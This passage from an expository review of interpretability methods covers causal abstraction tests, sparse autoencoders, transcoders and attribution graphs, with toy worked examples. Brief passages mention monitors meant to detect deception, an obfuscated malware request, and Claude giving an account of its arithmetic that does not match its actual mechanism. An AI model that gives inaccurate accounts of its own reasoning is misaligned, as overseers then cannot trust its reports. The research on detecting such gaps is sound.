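The neurons in the second block were harder to describe. A simple account lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. A more complicated account uses decision trees, which allow some satisfying assignments to reduce a neuron's activity. The table gives upper 95% confidence bounds on the error rates.

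| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at outputs would choose the simple account because it better preserves the network's answers, even though it is clearly worse at predicting what happens inside the network.

The likely explanation is that the simple lists together include all 32 assignments, so the account gives the answer "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network is correct on 99.76% of formulas, so the two would disagree on about 0.24%. Any other correct method for solving 2-SAT would agree with the network equally often, whether or not it resembled what the network does.

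The results also depend on the translations between activations and symbols. When turning symbols back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, although they had counted any neuron above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. In a second case study, on a network that adds numbers modulo 113, the published interpretation passed when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, but its second step failed on every input when they compared values rounded to one decimal place.

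Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the three-unit network shows a limitation. Suppose α reads s from unit 2, and γ maps s to the full state (s, s, 0). α always reads s correctly, and replacing the layer's state with γ's output never changes y, so all the conditions hold with no error. Yet α reads the one unit that carries s without affecting the output. The axioms test what a layer computes as a whole, so finding which part of the layer is responsible requires intervening on that part alone.

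### How certain a measured accuracy is

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, so the estimate is uncertain even when the test is well chosen. They may also watch the score as they run more swaps and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the score.

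For a sample of fixed size n, a standard bound says that with 95% confidence the estimate is within

√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true value. With 5,000 swaps, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The simplest interval that allows constant checking divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, and its margin at 5,000 swaps is 4.6 points.

A second method uses an imaginary gambler to narrow the interval. For each possible value of the true score, the gambler bets against that value as results arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out every value against which the gambler does so. When results vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the number of swaps needed to establish a high score by a factor of 10 to 30.

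The method also requires researchers to state which interventions the score covers, and the choice made a large difference in one study. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each intervention swapped the activity of a random selection of the retained units between two images. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no simplified network could be certified as agreeing with the original at least 90% of the time, but several could when the chance was 10%. The version that kept the 256 units with the most variable activity scored 68.9% at the 50% swap rate and 99.0% at the 10% rate. Calling it "99% faithful" without giving the swap rate is therefore misleading.

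A precise score can also fail to distinguish between hypotheses. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted prompt, replaced the activations in circuits of different sizes with those from an intact prompt, and measured how much of the model's name-prediction performance returned. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and the three name movers alone recovered 96.4%, with margins of error of about half a point. The name movers write the answer near the end, so restoring their outputs makes most of the earlier steps unnecessary. Their high score therefore doesn't mean that the other heads play no part in finding the name.

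Asiaee separates estimating a score from establishing that the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure, and claims to solve only the first problem. In the three-unit network, the IIA of the combined direction is exactly 100%. With enough swaps, the method would correctly certify that the IIA exceeds any lower threshold, but more swaps of the same kind would not reveal that the signal normally passes through unit 1.

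## Several explanations that pass the same causal tests

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% means that an algorithm and a network gave the same output after every swap. A different algorithm, or the same algorithm mapped to different parts of the network, might also score 100%. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine a single set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks and asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation.

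### Listing every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the candidate explanations of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

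The researchers ran two searches. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly when everything outside the circuit was removed. For each remaining circuit, they listed every way to assign logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons that matched the neurons' activations. In the second search, they started with two algorithms for computing XOR and tried every placement of the intermediate gates on groups of neurons.

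| What they listed | Condition for passing | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | computes XOR perfectly on its own | 85 |
| Gate assignments for those circuits | each gate's values match its neuron's activations | 45,543 |
| Placements of two given algorithms | IIA of 100% | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements, so the test settled neither which algorithm the network runs nor where.

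The largest of these numbers is the least troubling because the gate assignments only had to fit activations that occur naturally, so many of them might fail an intervention. The paper's appendix lists 24 gate assignments for one circuit in another XOR network, and two of them differ only in the final gate, which takes input from two neurons, P and Q. Under one assignment, the output is 1 whenever P is 0. Under the other, it is 1 when P is 0 and Q is 1. The two disagree only when P and Q are both 0, and no input produces that combination. A researcher therefore can't distinguish them by watching the network run, but could by setting both neurons to their 0 values.

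The placements did have to pass interventions. In the appendix network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect placements. Two of the four were

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

These two formulas describe the same calculation in the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two add a redundant step. The test therefore came close to singling out an algorithm for this network, but it did not single out a location, because either of two neurons could serve as "A or B".

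The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The gate assignment counts are also too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement.

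The number of explanations depended somewhat on training. Networks that learned more logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the number of circuits but increased the number of gate assignments, and had no significant effect on the placements.

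The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

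However, several working circuits do not always conflict. A network can contain two copies of the same step, as in the rule y = max(h₁, h₂), where either unit is enough. The correct explanation then includes both copies, so it is a mistake to report one of them as the whole circuit.

### A map that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any invertible map, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions.

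The network that adds three numbers can illustrate the proof. Suppose it adds the first two numbers before the third, but a researcher claims that it starts with the last two. Call their sum T. On [4, 5, 6], T is 11, so copying T into a run on [1, 3, 5] should give 1 + 11 = 12. The researcher can build a map that makes this happen:

1. Translate each hidden state into new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the whole state. Real numbers have unlimited digits, which leaves plenty of room. The researcher can now work out T from whichever coordinate the map assigns to it.
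2. Copy that coordinate from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. The result is a combination of coordinates that no input produces, so the map can still translate it back into any unused hidden state.
3. Choose a hidden state from which the network outputs 12, and do the same for every other combination.

The IIA is now 100%, but the map is a lookup table that the researcher filled in using the algorithm's answers. The network supplies only hidden states that lead to each possible output.

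The proof makes five assumptions, none of which concerns how the network reaches its answers. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different hidden states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost always meet this condition before training, if one ignores rounding. Every answer must be reachable from every layer. The network must have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must solve the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers.

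The proof doesn't show whether training can find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the linear map with a reversible neural network. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal: (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which might suggest that the network no longer used them by then. With nonlinear maps, this pattern vanished and the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even an untrained network reached over 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% under every map. They attribute this low score to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information seemed to be present.

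They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name-prediction task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet they found the variable in every model when they used nonlinear maps. The IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

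That last result seems to favour linear maps, and the researchers lean towards that reading, but they cannot formally justify it. They call the choice a dilemma because a linear map may miss variables that the network stores in another form, while a flexible map can find variables that the network doesn't use. There is no agreed rule for how much flexibility is too much.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

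One of their experiments suggests a way to limit the problem, which is to test the map on names that weren't in its training data. The IIA was low on sentences with such names. The earlier test sentences had also been new, but their names had appeared in the training data. A variable that records the order of the names shouldn't depend on whether the names are Juana and Kristi or some other pair, so the map had probably learned facts about particular names.

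A researcher can make this a requirement by listing, before training the map, the input changes that should not affect the variable. The held-out examples should then include those changes. A high score on a random sample of similar sentences is much weaker evidence, since the nonlinear maps achieved that on untrained models. The theorem does not conflict with this requirement, because its map is built with complete knowledge of the inputs and need not be learnable from a sample.

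### Linear maps can also join unrelated directions

The other obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although some variables need more than one dimension. It also notes that in neuroscience, where linear maps are also standard, some researchers consider them too permissive and others too restrictive.

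Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can fail too. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output, but a linear map can still make the model appear to choose between "is" and "are" by gender.

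Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1. We can also describe the state by z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g, which is an invertible linear change of coordinates. A sentence about a man then has z = (−1, 0), and one about a woman has z = (1, −2). Copying z₁ from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0). In the original coordinates, g is 1 and n is z₂ + g = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap appears to change only gender, but it also changes n because it holds n − g fixed.

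The paper proves that this can happen whenever one direction clearly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread, even if the two directions are completely unrelated. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, the maps that distributed alignment search normally uses. In the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, half of the misleading direction was inactive on natural inputs. In this case, the network may use both directions all the time for different purposes, which makes the problem harder to spot by looking for unusual activations.

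The researchers found a realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. One hypothesis is that the model stores a "carry" variable, set to 1 when the final digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If so, copying in a carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably. A slightly more flexible method, which followed the rotation with an invertible linear map on just two dimensions, succeeded.

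They next removed those two dimensions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after they removed two random dimensions. About 45% of random two-digit additions involve a carry, so a model that depended on these dimensions for carrying should have done far worse. The researchers acknowledge that later layers might have compensated. But they could also use the same difference between carry and no-carry problems to change answers by amounts other than 10. If the map can set how much a carry adds, the swap is poor evidence that the model contains a variable worth exactly 10.

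Fixing the class of maps therefore reduces the number of false matches but doesn't eliminate them. The removal test and the test with other amounts were more informative here than a higher IIA would have been.

### Remixing a dictionary

The same freedom exists in sparse autoencoders. An SAE approximates an activation as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and z lists their strengths. For any invertible matrix M,

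Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz)

The dictionary DM⁻¹ with strengths Mz therefore gives the same reconstruction on every input. Suppose an SAE has one feature for coffee and one for tennis, with strengths (1, 0) on a text about coffee and (0, 1) on a text about tennis. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes these strengths to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both new features are active on both texts, and neither tracks coffee or tennis alone, but the reconstruction error has not changed.

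Editing alone doesn't settle the matter, because a researcher can make any change in either set of coordinates. Removing coffee takes one change in the original dictionary and two in the rotated one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point for causal abstraction that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions doesn't show where the lower-level model represents each variable.

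Selecting the features requires a criterion other than reconstruction, which in an SAE is mainly a preference for few active features. The original strengths add up to 1 on each text, while the absolute values of the rotated ones add up to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours separate features for coffee and tennis. But this preference depends on an assumption about how networks represent things, which can be wrong, as it is for the diagonal feature in the three-unit network.

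### How far training runs agree

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points could share as few as about 30% of their features. This implies that sparsity isn't enough to single out one set of features. Paulo and Belrose took SAE features to be a practical way of dividing up activations rather than a universal set.

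Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that much better agreement is possible. They treat two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order, length or sign of their directions. To measure how close two dictionaries A and B of n features come to this, they pair each direction aᵢ in A with a different direction b_σ(i) in B and compute

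(1/n) max_σ Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|

The maximum is over all possible pairings σ. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are equivalent.

For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the score was about 0.80. This is consistent with the lower figure because an average similarity includes partial matches, which an overlap excludes. If 60% of the features matched exactly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the overlap would be 60% and the score would be 0.80. The researchers also chose the highest-scoring settings for each design, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one.

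The average also hides large differences between common and rare features:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A researcher who studies a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception, should therefore check whether a second training run finds it. Matching directions usually had matching descriptions. A language model rated how similar the descriptions were, giving 8.3 out of 10 for pairs of directions with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

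Song and colleagues explain the high agreement of TopK SAEs with a uniqueness theorem. Suppose each activation is a combination of at most k directions, and no two different combinations of that size give the same activation. Then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples must be equivalent. The theorem's set contains k·C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 16,384 features with two active at a time, this is about 36 quadrillion examples, while the researchers trained on 500 million tokens. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary, and TopK SAEs recovered a small artificial dictionary almost perfectly from far fewer than the theorem's set contains. The researchers treat agreement on real activations as empirical evidence, without a formal guarantee.

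Different runs can agree on incorrect features. On the three-unit network, every successful run would find the same misleading diagonal. Runs can also differ after largely recovering the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the SAEs had twice as many features as the true dictionary. Their average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because different runs had used the extra features differently.

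### Whether SAE features are basic units

Even perfect agreement would not show that the features are the right size. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and found that some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE's set of features was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, which split many features into interpretable parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

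This is good evidence against treating an SAE's dictionary as a final list of parts, but it doesn't show which description matches the network's computation. The direction for Einstein may lie close to those for scientists and Germany because the network uses these properties separately, or because it uses a single Einstein variable whose direction happens to resemble theirs. A researcher could remove only the part for Germany, then ask the network for Einstein's birthplace and profession. If the network uses the parts separately, only its answer about his birthplace should get worse.

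### Who chooses the variables

These results support a general objection to the correspondence standard. An intervention shows what happens when someone sets a variable, but a person must first decide which quantities count as variables. If no experiment can validate that decision, the correspondence standard seems to depend on human judgement as much as a standard based on agreement with accepted concepts does.

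The objection is partly right, but interventions can at least show that a choice is bad. Suppose someone proposes the total activity h₁ + h₂ + h₃ as a variable of the three-unit network, where y = h₁ + 2·h₃. Raising the total by 1 raises y by 1, 0 or 2, depending on whether the researcher changes h₁, h₂ or h₃. The total has no single effect on y, so it is a poor causal variable however natural it looks. Direction 1 does not have this problem. Several choices may pass tests like this, and researchers have proposed different ways of dealing with them.

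One safeguard is to state in advance which maps are permitted. Someone who tries rotations, then linear maps, then a small neural network, and reports whichever first reaches 95%, has given the hypothesis several chances to succeed. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the maps case by case, using linear ones where there is reason to expect a linear representation. Fitting the same maps to an untrained network shows how much of the score they can produce without any learned mechanism. These steps don't prove that the chosen class of maps is correct, but they let readers see what the result assumes.

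Another option is to accept a class of explanations instead of a single one. Nobody needs to choose between two dictionaries that list the same directions in a different order, or between the two XOR formulas that exchange 0 and 1. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a fixed pair of causal models can have more than one alignment between them. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that also predict the same results from interventions. If one explanation places "A or B" in the first neuron and another places it in the third, they may predict different results from disabling the first neuron.

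Researchers can also add constraints until only one explanation remains. Song and colleagues' theorem uses sparsity, and constructive causal abstraction requires each variable to have a separate block of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm. A constraint makes the remaining explanation more likely to be true only if there is independent reason to think the network satisfies that constraint.

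### When a practical claim needs a unique explanation

When several explanations pass the same causal tests, many claims don't depend on which one is correct. If a researcher reports that patching a direction reversed 70% of a model's answers on a set of prompts, that result holds regardless of how many mechanisms could explain it. The same is true of predictions on which all the explanations agree. For example, someone who only wants correct sums can ignore the order in which a network adds three numbers.

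To remove knowledge from a model, developers need to find every circuit that is sufficient to produce it, or test the edited model directly. Suppose they want to delete a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon, and they find one such circuit. If there is a second, deleting the first may change nothing, or the model may still reveal the knowledge when someone rephrases the question.

If a monitor might track either deception or a writing style, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the two occur together, but dangerous when they don't. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' illusion, because a direction can be useful for prediction and control without describing the normal mechanism. But usefulness can also depend on the mechanism, as when the maps for name order failed on unfamiliar names.

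Claims that something is absent need the most care. "This model has no variable for its overseer's beliefs" means little unless we specify which maps are allowed, because an unrestricted map could find such a variable in almost any network that distinguishes its inputs. If only linear maps are allowed, the claim is testable, but the model could still represent those beliefs nonlinearly.

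## Attribution graphs and weight decompositions: testing the computation itself

Sparse autoencoders and interchange interventions both work on a layer's activations. Even a correct account of the activations leaves open how the layer produced them. Suppose a layer takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If ReLU(z) stands for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the layer could use either of these formulas:

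| a, b | Formula A: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) | Formula B: ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

An SAE trained on the output would find the same feature ("exactly one input is 1") whichever formula the layer used. The formulas give different outputs on inputs that never occur, such as (0.5, 0.5), and when someone removes a term. On (1, 1), removing the first term leaves formula A's output at 0 but changes formula B's from 0 to −2.

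This limitation makes SAEs incomplete but not necessarily misleading. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that features that each have a single meaning and together reconstruct the activations validly describe what the activations contain, even if the computation is hard to follow in those terms. A method that tries to describe the computation can also go wrong by producing the right outputs through a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

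### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activation it takes as input. The transcoder makes its prediction using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

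The main advantage of transcoders is that they make circuits easier to trace. Two SAE features in different layers are separated by an MLP block, whose neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature on the other depends on everything else that is active. Transcoder features replace those neurons. If researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant weight.

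Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and D_k→ℓ holds the directions that those features write to layer ℓ, the prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ D_k→ℓ a_k

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions at all layers plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Its normalised error in predicting the MLP outputs was 21.7%.

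Replacing all the MLP blocks with the predictions produces a "replacement model". The researchers built one for a small 18-layer research model and tested it on words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next word matched the original's half of the time.

A replacement model that matches the original model's output only half the time is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They kept the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and added error terms equal to whatever the transcoder had failed to predict. These error terms guarantee that the local model gives exactly the original output, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation,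 which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

where a_s is the strength of s and w_s→t is the weight that connects them. A feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of t, and all the edges into t add up to its total input. No edges lead into the error terms, so nobody can trace them back any further.

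Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers removed the nodes and edges that contributed least to the output, which typically left a tenth of the nodes and lowered the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then sorted the remaining features into labelled groups by hand.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. To interpret the features active at the equals sign, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature, so they didn't have to guess meanings from sample passages.

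The graph had two main paths, one for the last digit and one for the sum's rough size. On the first, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for adding such a pair, which led to features for sums ending in 5. On the second, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) cite this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as a case where the model's explanation does not match its mechanism.

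If the graph is right, disturbing one path should leave the other mostly intact. The researchers tested this in the original model by setting each group of features to the negative of its normal strength. Suppressing the last-digit feature for either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 largely unchanged. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the feature for sums near 92 and left the last-digit path largely unchanged.

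The effects on the answer were less consistent. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which seems to fit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the rough size had not changed. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into either number. The evidence for two separate paths is stronger than the evidence for what the last-digit path does when half of its input is missing.

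Lindsey and colleagues found a stronger test in a different kind of text. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in academic citations, just before the year of publication. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The text contains no plus sign, so a feature that only recognised arithmetic problems should not be active there. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as the label implied, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

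### Planning a rhyme

Another graph led to a prediction about where in the text a feature matters. Claude completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that Claude looked for a rhyme before writing the second line rather than only at its end.

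Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", trying this at each position in the text. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed earlier words in the line, so that they led up to "habit" instead. If the features had merely promoted the word "rabbit" wherever they were added, the position would have mattered much less.

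They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they print ends in "hare" after they added "rabbit", so the count may include near misses. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

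### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Suppose a graph has feature A activating B, B activating C, and C making some word more likely. The edge from A to B comes from the direction that A writes and the direction that B reads. An experiment that suppresses A removes the first direction and measures the result along the second, so it largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers get the effect on B "for free" and the real test is whether C and the final word change as expected. In the addition example, the informative results are therefore the changes in the later features on each path and in the answer.

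Lindsey and colleagues also had some freedom to choose interventions that produced effects. They often had to set features to negative strengths, because setting them to zero changed too little, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. However, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results.

Ameisen and colleagues went beyond selected examples by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence implied by the graph was 0.72. This is a good result, although the correlation may include some of the feature pairs for which agreement is automatic.

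A more demanding test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, though it was closer to 0.6 for some layers and kinds of disturbance. The similarity fell further with each layer, and the changes differed even more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately but seemed slightly worse on this test, so lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a closer match in mechanism.

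Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One common reason for failure is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. The interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal this omission. On other prompts, error terms dominate. In a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace the source of the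 model's refusal.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

The two formulas at the start of this section show how a transcoder could mislead. If it is trained only on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, both formulas fit perfectly. Formula A never has more than one active term, while formula B has two on (1, 1), so a sparsity penalty favours A even if the layer uses B.

Olah produced a failure of this kind in a trained transcoder. The layer in his toy model replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using

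|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Transcoders trained on random lists learned this mechanism almost exactly. Olah then made one list, p, appear repeatedly in the training data. It had 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which recognises p and outputs p. The layer has nothing like this and treats p as it treats any other list. The transcoder memorised p because the sparsity penalty rewarded it for doing so: the true mechanism needs three active features on this input, and the memorised one needs only one. The effect grew with both the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

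The transcoder's output on p is correct, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem, but a small intervention does. With λ = 1 and b = 2, raising the first number in p from 1 to 1.1 raises the layer's first output to 1.1 and leaves the others at 1. In the transcoder, p·x rises from 3 to 3.1, the memorised feature rises from 1 to 1.1, and all three outputs become 1.1, because each output depends on inputs that should be irrelevant to it.

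Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder on such small changes as well as on outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table that lists how much each output changes per unit change in each input. For p, the correct table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorised feature puts a 1 in all nine positions for the first three inputs and outputs. The added penalty is the squared difference between the two tables,

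‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing a whole table for a real layer would take a great deal of computation. Multiplying both tables by random vectors and comparing the results takes little computation and gives the same answer on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the correct ones slightly distorted.

However, a transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have very large weights but are barely active, so they contribute almost nothing to the output. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. If a network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other things, which a readable description should leave out. The note, which Olah presents as very preliminary, shows that a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism in a simple setting, but it does not measure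 how often this happens in language models.

### Cross-layer shortcuts

Cross-layer transcoders can also introduce errors because each feature can write to every later layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders trained for single layers gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is accurate only if the intermediate layers repeat the same information without doing anything else with it.

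*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this on a network whose weights its authors set by hand. The network has two layers and takes four inputs, each 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ. The second layer combines the four resulting values, e to h, into

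i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

The lookup table fails to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose a and c are 1 while b and d are −1, so the values within each pair differ. Then e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to 0 in the real network lowers i to 0, but the lookup table contains no path from e to i, so anyone relying on it would expect no change.

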